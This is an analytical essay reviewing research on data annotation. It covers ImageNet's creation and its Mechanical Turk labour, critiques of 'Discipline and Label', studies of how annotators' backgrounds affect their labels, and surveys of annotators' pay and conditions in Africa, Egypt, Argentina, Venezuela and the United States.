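The first theme is the belief that more data is always better. In the early years of the competition, most entries used features that researchers designed by hand. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues in Toronto won with a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculating units. Training it meant setting 60 million adjustable numbers, which required a dataset of ImageNet's size. The best error rate fell from about 25% to 16% in a year. Five years later, researchers at Google were using an internal collection of 300 million images, and people in other fields were building their own versions of ImageNet for music or three-dimensional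 shapes.

Denton and colleagues call this belief an "ideological formation", but it was partly true, because larger datasets did produce more accurate models. Their better objection is that the belief turned complaints about unfairness into complaints about too little data. If a system fails on Black faces and the only explanation offered is that it had too few examples, only the companies with the largest collections can fix it.

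The second theme is that the visible world comes already divided into things with names. Li said that ImageNet would "map out the entire world of objects". In a 2012 talk, she pointed out that small children recognise thousands of categories without being taught, and she showed a description that an undergraduate had written after glimpsing a picture for a fraction of a second. She said the student was "not special", and the audience laughed. Denton and colleagues take the joke to imply that everyone sees the same things, so it makes no difference who does the looking.

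This is the study's best argument because it connects an idea about vision to a way of hiring people. A team that thought anyone with working eyes could label pictures, whatever their experience, did not have to ask who its labellers were and could send the pictures to whoever was cheapest and fastest.

The evidence only partly supports the argument. Deng and colleagues wrote that workers "do not always agree with each other", and they created their voting system for that reason. They evidently knew that people differ in what they see, but they treated the differences as an obstacle to finding the right label.

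### "A Godsend Emerges"

The third theme is labour, and most of the evidence for it comes from the creators' slides. The 2017 slides announce the arrival of Mechanical Turk with the words "A Godsend Emerges", and Li used "godsend" again in a talk two years later. The creators also called the workers heroes, but Denton and colleagues observe that, unlike most heroes, they were left unnamed.

A slide from 2010 pairs the question "So are we exploiting chained prisoners?" with a cartoon of a tired convict wearing a ball and chain. The answer, on the following slides, is a set of survey statistics from Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University. Most of the workers he surveyed did the tasks on top of a full-time job, and most earned less than $100 a week from them. One slide marks a typical Stanford graduate student's income on its chart for comparison. Another places the ImageNet logo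 on a graph of investors' confidence recovering after the financial crisis, with a note that the project had hired more than 25,000 workers in that time.

Denton and colleagues read the graph as a joke, and the convict is obviously a joke too. But such jokes show that the creators had thought of exploitation and expected their audience to have thought of it too. In their answer, the creators discussed Mechanical Turk workers in general and did not say what ImageNet paid.

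According to the study, the creators never disclosed what they paid the workers or which countries most of them lived in. *The Very Human Labor That Powers Artificial Intelligence*, in The Nation, gives an estimate of $2 an hour for average earnings on Mechanical Turk, but nobody can say whether ImageNet paid more or less. The creators could have disclosed the pay, since Rashtchian and colleagues published what they paid for their Flickr captions in the same year as Li's slides.

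Denton and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they also write that the workers "are not acknowledged". Near the end of the 2017 slides, the creators thank 34 contributors, friends and advisers by name, from professors to graduate students, and underneath them "49k Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers". This acknowledges the workers, though more as a quantity than as people. Printing 49,000 names would have been impractical, and the creators may have known the workers only by their account numbers.

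### What the sources can support

None of the fifteen texts is by a labeller, so the study is much stronger on how the creators left the workers out than on how the workers lived. It establishes that the creators chose Mechanical Turk for its speed, scale and low cost, and that they said little publicly about the people they hired. Slides and papers are good evidence for both points.

Some of its other claims lack the evidence they need. It says that the platform made workers interchangeable and "stripped" them of their "interpretive capabilities" in the task. The creators may have seen it that way, but a person deciding whether a blurred cat is Burmese is still interpreting the image. To find out how the workers saw the job, Denton and colleagues would have had to ask them, as their own second research question called for, though finding anonymous workers ten years later would have been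 difficult.

The slides are also some evidence against the claim that workers had no "rules for interpretation". The team found that some workers were not reading the definitions, which matter because "keyboard", for example, can also mean a board with hooks for hanging keys. The team added a quiz on the definition and apparently let workers report that a concept could not be pictured. These modest measures mainly served to control quality, but they also gave workers some guidance and at least one way to object to a category.

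A genealogy should also make it plausible that things could have gone differently, and the creators' own papers help more with this than the study's commentary does. LabelMe, an earlier collection, let its annotators choose which objects to mark and what to call them. In the ESP game, pairs of players labelled pictures for fun by trying to type the same word. Both treated labellers differently from ImageNet, but they had drawbacks for what Li wanted, because LabelMe's object names were not standardised and ESP players tended to type general words such as "bird" when ImageNet needed "sparrow". The work could therefore have been organised differently, but the dataset would probably have been smaller or coarser.

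Denton and colleagues rightly praise ImageNet's creators for being unusually open about how they worked. We know about the convict, the miserable undergraduates and the 19 years because Li and her colleagues put their slides online. A genealogist who works from texts would find almost nothing to criticise in a company that publishes nothing about its labelling, so the most open teams are likely to get the most critical histories.

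### The nine versions

The study's account ends soon after many of ImageNet's pictures of people were removed. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) continue the history and count five official versions of the dataset and at least four made by other researchers. The version used in the competition has 1,000 categories, only three of which are kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. Even so, about 17% of its images contain a face, because people also appear in pictures of other things.

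The largest change came in 2021, when the creators cut the full dataset's 2,832 categories of people to 158. They removed 1,593 as potentially offensive and 1,081 as impossible to see in a picture. Luccioni and Crawford found that "friend" and "stranger" remained, although nobody can tell from a photograph whether two people know each other. They also found that 25,593 images from deleted categories were still in the dataset under other labels. Some pictures once labelled "lover", for instance, were now labelled "bosom".

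Few model builders seem to have switched to the cleaned version. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models in a popular online library that had been trained on the full dataset. Only 20 of them came out after the cleaned version did, and just one of those 20 used it. Many builders used the 2011 version, which the official website no longer offers, and others used copies that Google and Microsoft had made for themselves.

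Denton and colleagues would call this infrastructure. Once thousands of people have built on a dataset, its makers can correct it without changing what anyone uses. Luccioni writes in *9 Ways To See A Dataset* that ImageNet's method, copying images from the web and having Mechanical Turk workers check them, became the standard way to create an AI dataset. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* classes this sort of labelling as ghost work.

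### ImageNet in 2026

The competition ended in 2017, but ImageNet is still in constant use. According to Volkov and colleagues, the most commonly reported measure in visual recognition remains top-1 accuracy on the 1,000-category version, which is the share of pictures whose label matches the model's top prediction. Most researchers still use the labels from 2012.

Volkov and colleagues checked the labels of 50,000 pictures and found that about 12% are wrong, including those of the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. They also found that a third of the pictures should have more than one label.

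These results are hard to reconcile with the creators' own checks. Deng and colleagues reported in 2009 that 99.7% of the images they tested were correct. Russakovsky and colleagues later examined 1,500 pictures from the competition's test set and found five errors, so again 99.7% were correct. At the error rate Volkov and colleagues found, there would have been about 180. Differences between the pictures cannot explain the gap, because the creators had divided them at random between the test set and the set checked in 2026.

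The most likely explanation is that the two teams were asking different questions. The creators apparently wanted to know whether a picture could pass as an example of its category. Volkov and colleagues looked up species, rewrote the definitions of categories that did not match their pictures, and recorded everything a viewer would notice immediately. They started by writing guidelines for trained annotators to follow, but had to keep revising the guidelines as new problems appeared.

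The corrections affect some models more than others. The score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rises from 72.5% to 77.6% on the pictures that have a valid label. EVA-02, a vision model trained on ImageNet's own labels, scores 91.3% before and 91.4% after. A model trained on the old labels has probably learned some of their mistakes, and it gets credit for repeating them when researchers score it against the same labels.

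Volkov and colleagues trained their seven annotators themselves. They report that the annotators were aged between 16 and 50 and came from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia. Some were dog enthusiasts or car buffs, and the researchers tried to give them categories they knew about. The researchers also warn that a European team may have misjudged unfamiliar things, such as the abaya, a robe worn by many Muslim women. ImageNet's creators published no such description of their 49,000 workers, so nobody can work out which things those workers found unfamiliar.

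## A genealogy of data annotation

The missing description of ImageNet's 49,000 workers matters only if it matters who labels a picture. In *Discipline and Label*, Smart and colleagues argue that it does. They extend the genealogical method from a single dataset to labelling in general. The title alludes to Foucault's *Discipline and Punish*, but their history starts in the psychology laboratory.

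Smart and colleagues argue that an annotator at a screen does much the same thing as a participant in a computerised psychology experiment. Machine learning developers assume that a few annotators can speak for everyone, much as psychologists assumed that what they learned from a few students held for humanity. Most of those students came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which psychologists call "WEIRD". Most annotators, on this account, live elsewhere but apply categories written in WEIRD societies. Smart and colleagues conclude that annotation is social categorisation, the sorting of people and their words into social kinds, and that annotators do it under somebody else's instructions.

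### The annotator as experimental subject

Psychologists used to run experiments with pencil, paper and a stopwatch. In 1954 Paul Fitts used such methods to work out a law relating the speed of a movement to its accuracy. Computers spread through laboratories from the 1970s and let researchers show every participant the same thing and time the responses precisely. But the experiments lost ecological validity, or resemblance to ordinary life, because clicking on small red squares is not much like cooking dinner. Similarly, an annotator who sees a stranger's tweet with a few buttons under it lacks the context in which people normally interpret a remark.

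Smart and colleagues then raise David Hume's problem of induction, the question of what justifies a conclusion about unobserved cases. Psychologists rely on statistics to generalise from a sample to a population, and developers rely on a model trained on labelled examples. Both groups assume the regularity they want to demonstrate.

This objection to annotation is too strong, because it applies equally to all empirical science. Fitts's law came from a small number of people, and Smart and colleagues themselves say that it is still confirmed today. Generalising from a few people is safe when people do not differ much on the task, so experiments are needed to find out whether annotators differ.

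Unlike a psychologist, who measures the participant, a developer uses the annotator to measure something else, such as a tweet. If every annotator would give the same answer, the developer does not need to know anything about them, so the psychologist's problem arises in annotation only when the label depends partly on who gives it.

### Likeness or descent?

Smart and colleagues mostly establish that data annotation resembles practices in psychology, but two practices can be alike without one having come from the other. Their main historical link is that inferential statistics became standard in psychology between about 1940 and 1955, the same period in which artificial intelligence was taking shape as a field. A genealogy needs people, tools or workplaces that passed from psychology into annotation, and there is some evidence of these.

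The clearest case is WordNet, the source of ImageNet's categories. According to Princeton University, WordNet began with George Miller, a founder of cognitive psychology who was interested in how people learn and recognise words. ImageNet's workers were therefore filling in a scheme that a psychologist had begun. Vision research also influenced the speed of the work, which Li's team justified by the length of an eye fixation. Li and Krishna (2022) later cited cognitive neuroscience findings that people can tell a tiger from a lamb within 300 milliseconds.

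Annotation also borrowed its usual measure of agreement. Two people who label tweets at random will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers use a statistic called kappa, which counts only the agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa statistic is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, urged researchers on language and computing to adopt it from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Later papers that use it, such as *Assessing System Agreement and Instance Difficulty in the Lexical Sample Tasks*, cite a 1960 paper by Jacob Cohen in the journal *Educational and Psychological Measurement*. Researchers also adopted some of the vocabulary that accompanied the statistic. *A Corpus-Based Investigation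 of Definite Description Use*, which follows Carletta, calls the people who labelled its phrases "subjects".

The two fields also share workplaces. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, began with a focus on experimental psychology and later expanded into AI training, according to Oxford University Innovation's *Prolific*. Influence also ran the other way, since Smart and colleagues report that psychologists moved quickly onto online platforms after critics complained about their WEIRD samples.

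Other kinds of annotation have different origins. Developers ask people to compare a chatbot's answers, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the idea behind this practice to behavioural economics, reinforcement learning and much older attempts to quantify human values. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) also find a tangled history, in which engineers came to treat costs, rewards and preferences alike although they are different things.

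Data annotation thus inherited some of its categories, its statistics and at least one platform from psychology. Smart and colleagues emphasise the labelling task itself most, but nothing here shows that anyone copied it from a laboratory. The census forms behind MNIST's digits suggest that the task may be as closely related to office paperwork as to psychology experiments.

### Whose categories?

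Technologists who write instructions for labelling race or gender often fall back, for legal and policy reasons, on what Smart and colleagues call "state categories", the ones used on censuses, identity cards and hospital forms. Following the political scientist James Scott, Smart and colleagues compare these categories to maps, which show only what the mapmaker needs. Such a simplification does little harm unless a company or a government has the power to treat people according to it.

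Categories also change, partly because people take up the labels that others give them and alter what they mean, but a dataset keeps the categories as they were when it was annotated. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah et al., 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, cites evidence that people tagged images by race and weight more often during periods of social unrest. Those tags stay in the dataset after the unrest ends.

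This account fits the labelling of race, gender or insults well. Smart and colleagues go further and describe much of annotation as essentially social categorisation, which is hard to accept when the task is to identify a dog breed, such as whippets.

Smart and colleagues' most original suggestion is an "inverse WEIRD" effect. Psychologists studied people in rich Western countries and generalised to everyone else. In annotation, people in poorer countries judge pictures and sentences from rich ones, and companies build those judgements into products used in the rich countries. They present this effect as likely rather than as a finding.

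It is not certain that the annotators live in poorer countries, as the argument requires. Smart and colleagues concede that reliable figures are scarce because companies keep them private. Munir and colleagues report that annotation tools usually require a desktop computer, which excludes the roughly 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies who have only a smartphone. Most of the studies in their review relied on the Global North, and the people who captioned Flickr30K were supposed to be residents of the United States. Both accounts could be accurate if outsourcing firms hire in poorer countries while academics recruit closer to home. But then the inverse effect would appear mainly in commercial datasets that outsiders cannot inspect.

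There is also a tension in the argument, because annotators who faithfully apply Western instructions should produce labels that contain Western categories, while those who rely on their own judgement should produce something else. Smart and colleagues answer that labels are a mixture, "a kind of Frankenstein form", that also includes annotators' guesses about what the client wants. This is plausible, particularly since Munir and colleagues describe workers who suppress their own views for fear of not being paid. But almost any label would fit the theory unless researchers measure how much each of these sources contributes.

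### Experiments on dialect

Smart and colleagues object above all to treating annotators as "interchangeable units of human computation". They draw on *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which describes an experiment with tweets in African American English, a dialect common among, but not limited to, African Americans.

Sap and colleagues studied two large collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for abuse. In both, tweets with features of African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive" (the correlations were 0.42 and 0.35). Among tweets that crowdworkers had considered harmless, a model trained on one collection flagged 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in White-aligned English.

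The researchers then had Mechanical Turk workers label 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five workers per tweet in each. Some workers saw only the tweet. Others also saw its likely dialect, and the researchers asked a third group to consider the author's likely race. The workers said whether the tweet could offend anyone and whether it offended them personally. These are the results for tweets in African American English.

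| What workers were told | "Yes, it could offend anyone" | "Yes, it offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Smart and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the biases "completely disappeared" once annotators knew the dialect. The share of "yes" answers about offending anyone fell by about nine percentage points, and the smaller fall in personal offence was not statistically significant. Nobody knows what an unbiased group would have answered, so the experiment cannot show how much bias was left. Smart and colleagues do point out that some workers may have changed their answers only to avoid seeming racist.

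The experiment is also weak evidence about whether annotators are interchangeable, because it varied what the workers knew, not what kind of people they were. It supports a different part of the argument, that annotators need context. It also shows how much the wording of the client's question affects the answers. Among workers who received no extra information, asking about "you" instead of "anyone" lowered the share of "yes" answers by more than 15 percentage points, a bigger change than either hint produced. Smart and colleagues rightly say that, of the influences on annotation, clients have the most control over task design. A client can ask annotators for a personal reaction or ask them to check a post against a list of features, which reduces the influence of their own opinions but does not eliminate it.

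Sap and other collaborators later compared annotators in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021). In one part, 641 people rated 15 posts, and in another, 173 people rated about 600. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Annotators' race did not affect how they rated the dialect, though the researchers had expected it to.

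### One hundred and four raters

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings for each item. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people rate each of 350 conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The raters answered 16 questions about each conversation. They all lived in the United States, and the team aimed for a balance of age groups and races. The team removed 19 raters for careless work, such as answering suspiciously fast, which left 104. Mark Díaz and Ding Wang worked on both *DICES Dataset* and *Discipline and Label*.

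*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2023) describes a conversation in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they return. Nine of the 25 White raters called this unsafe, compared with 16 of the 23 Black raters. A majority vote among three raters would therefore label it unsafe about three times in ten if all three came from the White group, and nearly eight times in ten if all came from the Black group.

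That example is not typical. Homan and colleagues analysed these ratings together with a second set, in which people in India and the United States had rated 990 other conversations. Across all 252 raters, neither race nor gender had a clear effect with other traits held constant. The combination of the two mattered more. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. Age had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. According to the text, older people gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a graph's caption, "unsafe" ratings decrease with age.

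### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly find that people differ in how they label, but that knowing someone's demographic group is not much help in predicting how.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed more than 205,000 labels by over 8,000 people from four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive language. In two of the datasets, none of the annotators' traits had a clear effect alone, but some had an effect in combination with each other or with the wording of a post. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. In another, older conservatives gave lower ratings for hate speech than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

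The third dataset comes closest to testing the WEIRD argument. For *D3CODE* (2024), researchers recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to judge online comments. Each person rated 40 comments for offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 5, according to *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023). Maurer and colleagues randomly split these people into two halves of similar make-up and analysed each half separately. Living in Egypt or China affected the ratings in combination with other factors, such as age, social status or a belief in equality. But only about half of the effects appeared in both halves, so a client who hired a second panel with the same mix of people could not rely on getting the same pattern of labels.

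In the fourth dataset, the most consistent predictors of the label were whether a person minded seeing the comment and whether they wanted it removed. This is not very informative, because asking either question is close to asking for the label itself.

Other studies of how annotators' backgrounds affect their labels have similarly mixed results. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels for sexism, leaving 8% for annotators' demographics and everything else. Yet the odds that an annotator from Africa would call a tweet sexist were only about 6% of those for the comparison group. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports no relevant association between annotators' backgrounds and their labels. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that workers' political ideology was moderately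 associated with labelling election posts as speculation, but their political affiliation had little to do with labelling them as conspiracy theories. The study used only 34 workers, too few to separate the effects of politics from those of personal habits.

Annotators' personal habits can affect their labels even in a dry task. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another. One chose "neutral" more often than the others, and another was the most inclined to see a contradiction.

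These results count against interchangeability, at least for subjective tasks. They give less support to the WEIRD argument, which depends on differences between large groups. They fit better with Smart and colleagues' objection to categories that "flatten" annotators' identities "into numerically convenient measures of diversity". A client who hired annotators by demographic quota would be flattening their identities in this way, and would probably learn little about how they would label.

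### Ground truth and right answers

Smart and colleagues call ground truth "essentially a construct of human consensus", but they also say that experts and developers decide what counts as correct and pass their definitions down to annotators. These two claims can conflict, as the chatbot conversations show. Aroyo and colleagues found that the majority of the crowd disagreed with the "gold" label in 34% of the 350 conversations. One in-house expert had assigned that label and five others had checked it. In nearly all of these disagreements, the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the crowd considered it safe. If consensus determined ground truth, the crowd's label would be correct, but a company would normally use the expert's.

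The expert may well have been right, since these experts write the rating guidelines and presumably know them better. Aroyo and colleagues admit that they cannot yet fully separate sincere disagreement from mistakes and badly designed questions. Munir and colleagues cite a study in which changing the makeup of the panel altered 14% of decisions about toxicity.

An obvious reply is that many tasks have right answers. *Cross-lingual Opinions and Emotions Mining in Comparable Documents* (2025) cites typical agreement of 0.93 to 0.95 for objective tasks, such as marking which words are nouns, and 0.67 to 0.70 for subjective ones. In the experiment on tweets, pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time about whether a tweet could offend anyone, but kappa was only 0.48 because they would have agreed about 54% of the time by chance. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, adds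 that demographic traits do not consistently explain differences in tasks such as judging how similar two words are.

Smart and colleagues reply that no instructions can make annotation completely objective, and they mention researchers who say the same of medical decisions. That is true, but a little subjectivity in noun labels does little damage. They go too far when they write that ground truth does not exist independently of the minds of developers and annotators. People make the labels, but the sidewinder in ImageNet was a sidewinder throughout the years it was labelled a viper, and no consensus could have changed that. Whether a joke is offensive does depend on people's reactions, so somebody has to choose whose reactions count. The argument of *Discipline and Label* is strong for labels of that kind and much weaker for labels that identify animals.

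### Why not let models do the labelling?

If human annotators disagree and are badly paid, a company might prefer to have a model label the data. Smart and colleagues consider this option at the end of *Discipline and Label*. They know that others propose it as a way around the problems they describe, but they refuse to endorse it, writing that their argument is "social and political" rather than technical.

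Munir and colleagues raise technical objections. They report that people who check a model's suggestions tend to accept any that look plausible, and they warn that training models on the labels of other models could replace many human views with a single one. Such objections might weaken as models improve, but Smart and colleagues' objection would stand even if a model labelled data more accurately than any person.

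They leave most of the reasoning unstated. They want clients to treat annotators as "full human beings" and annotation as serious work, and they say that justice means facing the inequality that produces so many annotators. Automation would do nothing about that inequality. The companies that now define the categories would also keep that power, without annotators who might object to a category.

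This is a reasonable case against treating automation as a remedy for injustice, but it does not show that annotators would be better off keeping work that Smart and colleagues call exploitative. That depends on what other jobs the annotators could get and what they want. Smart and colleagues did not interview any annotators and rely on other researchers' fieldwork.

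## What studies of the workers themselves found

To find out what labellers do, researchers have to watch them or ask them. *Everybody knows what a pothole is* (Bennett, Catanzariti and Tollon, 2025) contrasts the view of labelling that Denton and colleagues found in ImageNet's texts with field studies in which annotation required a good deal of interpretation.

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022), one of the most detailed of these field studies, covers three crowdwork platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Buenos Aires. Miceli and Posada collected 210 documents containing instructions for workers and conducted 55 interviews. They report interviewing 41 data workers, six managers of outsourcing firms and eight people at companies that buy the work, although their list of interviews includes 43 workers. They also did tasks on the platforms, and one of them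 watched the firm's staff at work.

The researchers found the Venezuelan workers through Facebook and Discord groups, so they missed workers without contacts in such groups. The Argentine firm's managers let a researcher in after months of requests and a non-disclosure agreement, so the workers there knew that their employer had approved the visit. This may have made them more polite about the firm.

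### Foucault's idea of a dispositif

Miceli and Posada borrow their main concept, the *dispositif*, from Foucault. It is a network of elements, such as written rules, habits, roles, tools and buildings, that together steer what people do. In a prison, for example, the cells, timetable, staff reports and categories of inmate support each other, so a prisoner who ignores one is soon constrained by the others.

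Foucault thought each dispositif forms in response to an urgent need. For data work, according to Miceli and Posada, that need is the AI industry's demand for more and cheaper data. Foucault left no procedure for studying a dispositif, so Miceli and Posada adapted one from later writers. They examined the instructions clients wrote, what workers and managers did with them, and the objects that embody them, such as menus and scores. They mostly describe how this arrangement operates, rather than how it came about, which is what a genealogist would ask. This lets them show what happens when a worker disagrees with a label, which the ImageNet study could not.

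### How the client's categories reach the data

In one task, workers had to sort photographs of faces by race. The options were White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous, and workers could choose Ambiguous only if they could not identify the person's race. This American scheme made no sense to many of the Latin Americans doing the task. Miceli and Posada infer that clients used such categories to limit their legal risk in the United States.

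Workers who disagreed with the instructions saw the same categories on the screen, in a list that nobody on the platforms could change. A program then compared their answers with existing labels. It showed them the same item again later and treated a changed answer as spam. The interviews and earlier research on Mechanical Turk suggest that the program also compared workers' answers with one another and assumed that the most common answer was correct.

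Workers responded by writing guides for each other, in Spanish, so that nobody would stray from the majority. This was sensible, but majority voting requires workers' mistakes to be independent, and with shared guides they no longer were. If five people follow the same guide, their five votes may be little more reliable than one.

Workers with low scores could lose a task or their whole account. One set of instructions included the warning "Judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid". The platforms paid out only after a worker had earned between $5 and $12, and anyone who lost an account before then lost the money too. Juan, a worker in the study, said his platform banned him although his accuracy was high. He opened a new account with the same email address, worked for another week, and lost that account and its earnings as well.

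At the Argentine firm, which Miceli and Posada call Alamo, team leaders and reviewers did much of this checking. They held meetings before each project so that everyone would interpret the data the same way. An engineer at a German client company described noise as "what doesn't fit your guidelines."

Clients have good reasons to want uniform answers. One platform's trainers told recruits to think like machines, and explained that a self-driving car might crash into a police vehicle if someone had labelled that vehicle as an ordinary car. Uniformity is harder to defend when the instructions are wrong. One client's labels for street scenes at first covered pedestrians who were sitting but not people lying on benches or on the ground, for whom the client later added a label. Another client told workers not to count an antisemitic meme as racist.

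The workers on these platforms still interpreted the data, unlike ImageNet's workers as Denton and colleagues described them, but they had to guess how the client would interpret it. Yolima, a Venezuelan worker, made most of her mistakes on bathrooms, because what she considered a shower counted as something else on the platform.

Miceli and Posada did not compare these labels with labels from workers who were free to disagree, so the study cannot show how much all this changed the data. Their evidence shows that the dispositif produces compliant workers, but they also write that this is its goal. The clients they interviewed wanted data that suited their products, and obedience may have been only a means to that.

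### What workers could contest

Workers at Alamo could object more freely than workers on the platforms. They had organised to become permanent staff with fixed salaries, and were negotiating for home working and better healthcare. In 2020 the firm let them work from home, as staff in its other departments already could, probably in part because of the pandemic.

The workers had less influence over the labels. Alamo's managers drafted some instructions jointly with its largest client, but workers' concerns had to pass through several managers and rarely reached a client. Workers invented the categories in only one of the projects the researchers observed. The client wanted vehicle names in "neutral" Spanish, and the staff, who spoke Argentine Spanish, spent a lot of time debating which words counted as neutral.

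On two of the three platforms, workers could not send comments to clients. The third had a comment box for people who assessed search results. Juan said that even asking a question in his platform's official chat channel could get a worker banned. Contracts and privacy policies were in English, which most of the Venezuelans read poorly, so many signed without fully understanding them. Workers resisted mainly by using private groups to warn each other about faulty tasks and unreliable clients.

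### Three surveys of pay, hours and contracts

Interviews can explain how a ban works but not how many people have experienced one. Three recent surveys, each of a different kind of worker, provide some numbers.

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* includes a questionnaire that researchers at a Swiss university and NGO designed with the African Content Moderators Union. The paper does not name the project's outside funder. The union distributed the link through its own network, and 81 people responded. Of these, 78 were content moderators, who check social media posts. Only 21 had labelled data, although moderators' decisions also become training material for automatic filters.

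Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) recruited respondents for *Data Work in Egypt* by posting a 133-question survey as a task on Microworkers and Clickworker, and 639 people completed it. The researchers belong to DiPLab, a group that studies platform labour, and they acknowledge financial support without naming its source.

The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy organisation TechEquity published the American survey, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, in September 2025. It draws on 160 questionnaires and 15 interviews. The organisers tested the questions on union members, then recruited participants through social media and workers' networks.

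| | Africa (mostly Kenya) | Egypt | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Project ran August 2024–March 2025 | May–September 2024 | April–July 2025 |
| Pay | Most often $251–500 a month (34 of 58 people) | Average $58.76 a month, or $1.22 an hour | Median $15 an hour |
| Hours | More than 8 a day for 38 of 62 people | Average 12.3 a week | Median 29 paid hours a week |
| Contracts | A year or less, or no contract, for 49 of 63 people | Piecework through platforms | 45% part-time employees, 36% full-time employees, 19% independent contractors |

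The African figures come mostly from former employees of Sama, an American outsourcing firm with a large operation in Nairobi. Of the 68 people who named an employer, 48 had worked for Sama, which also accounted for 14 of the 15 contracts shorter than three months. The paper reports that 42 of 58 people earned $500 a month or less, compared with average earnings of $590 in Kenya. That count leaves out five people who earned under $100, so the correct figure is 47, or 81%.

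The paper acknowledges that its sample is exploratory and not representative, but describes poor conditions as "consistent across companies and countries". That claim is too strong, because 94% of those who gave a location were in Kenya and only eight people reported a salary from the second-largest outsourcing firm in the sample. The survey is better evidence about Sama, where nearly half the workers with contracts for six to eight hours a day said they worked longer.

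Egyptian data workers earned little on the platforms mainly because they worked few hours there. Raymond and colleagues compare their average monthly income of $58.76 with a monthly minimum wage of about $147, but the minimum wage is for a regular job and the data workers worked about 12 hours a week. Their hourly rate of $1.22 was slightly above the national average of $1.01. At $1.22 an hour, someone could earn the monthly minimum wage in about 120 hours, if the platforms had enough tasks.

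Workers' incomes varied widely, and almost half of those who reported the previous month's earnings had made less than $30. Workers also had trouble getting their money. One described waiting 39 days before his earnings even reached PayPal, and 120 people had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to transfer their pay.

The report also states that hourly rates have been "frozen" since 2018. Its earlier figure, $4.43, is far higher than $1.22, but it comes from a survey of different people across 75 countries. The comparison therefore does not show whether Egyptian rates changed.

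In the United States, unpaid waiting lowers the effective hourly wage. About two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone with the median wage and hours makes $435 a week, which comes to $13.59 an hour with three unpaid hours of waiting and $11.76 with eight. More than half also took unpaid tests to qualify for work. Nearly a third had been through a suspension, usually without pay.

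AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that American data workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries. The comparison is fair on insecurity, since suspensions, unexplained scores and unpaid time appear in both places, but wrong on pay, since the American median is about 12 times the Egyptian average. Angry workers are more likely to answer a union's questionnaire, so these percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole American workforce.

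### Income, flexibility and care

Many of the same workers value their jobs. Every Alamo worker whom Miceli and Posada interviewed was satisfied with the firm, although it paid the legal minimum, equivalent to $1.70 an hour in 2019. Several had come from informal cleaning or building work and were proud to have a desk. One of them, Nati, started as an annotator and became an analyst in the quality department. She said she felt appreciated at work for the first time.

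This satisfaction depends partly on whom Alamo hired. A manager said the company recruited in slums and preferred to turn away candidates who seemed likely to find a job elsewhere. People with no better offer are likely to be grateful for an ordinary one, so their satisfaction reflects their alternatives as well as the job at Alamo.

The Venezuelan workers earned about $20 a week on average, when the country's minimum wage was, by their account, about $1 a month. They were paid in dollars, which held their value while the local currency collapsed. One woman with diabetes used her platform income to buy insulin and could not risk going out to work during the pandemic. Because she needed the platform so badly, it was dangerous for her to argue with its rules.

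American respondents valued working from home at hours they chose. About a third reported a disability, and some interviewees said that illness or caring for relatives kept them out of conventional jobs. But only three of the 42 people who answered a question about disability adjustments had received any. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes similar workers in Europe, where many of the more than 5,000 platform workers surveyed were highly educated migrants or people with family members to look after.

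Some annotators also care about the results of their work. *Annotating with care, for care* (He, 2026) describes Zhang Na, an annotator in rural north-western China who recognised a road sign near her home town while labelling data for self-driving cars. She realised that a mistake could send a neighbour down a dangerous road, and she has started checking road signs and building works on her walks. Over 70% of the annotators in her county are women from nearby villages, and many who began with only basic computer skills are now certified "AI trainers".

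He's interviews also include accounts of serious harm. One woman had to label pornographic audio while she was pregnant, and the voices made her physically sick. Her employer had few other tasks to offer, so she eventually took low-paid leave. He reasonably argues against treating these women simply as victims, but their conscientious work does not make the conditions acceptable, and it may even help an employer get careful work without paying more.

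These accounts are evidence against the view that the work is purely exploitative, though they do not show that the pay is fair. They also suggest that many workers would be worse off if a client responded to criticism by withdrawing the work.
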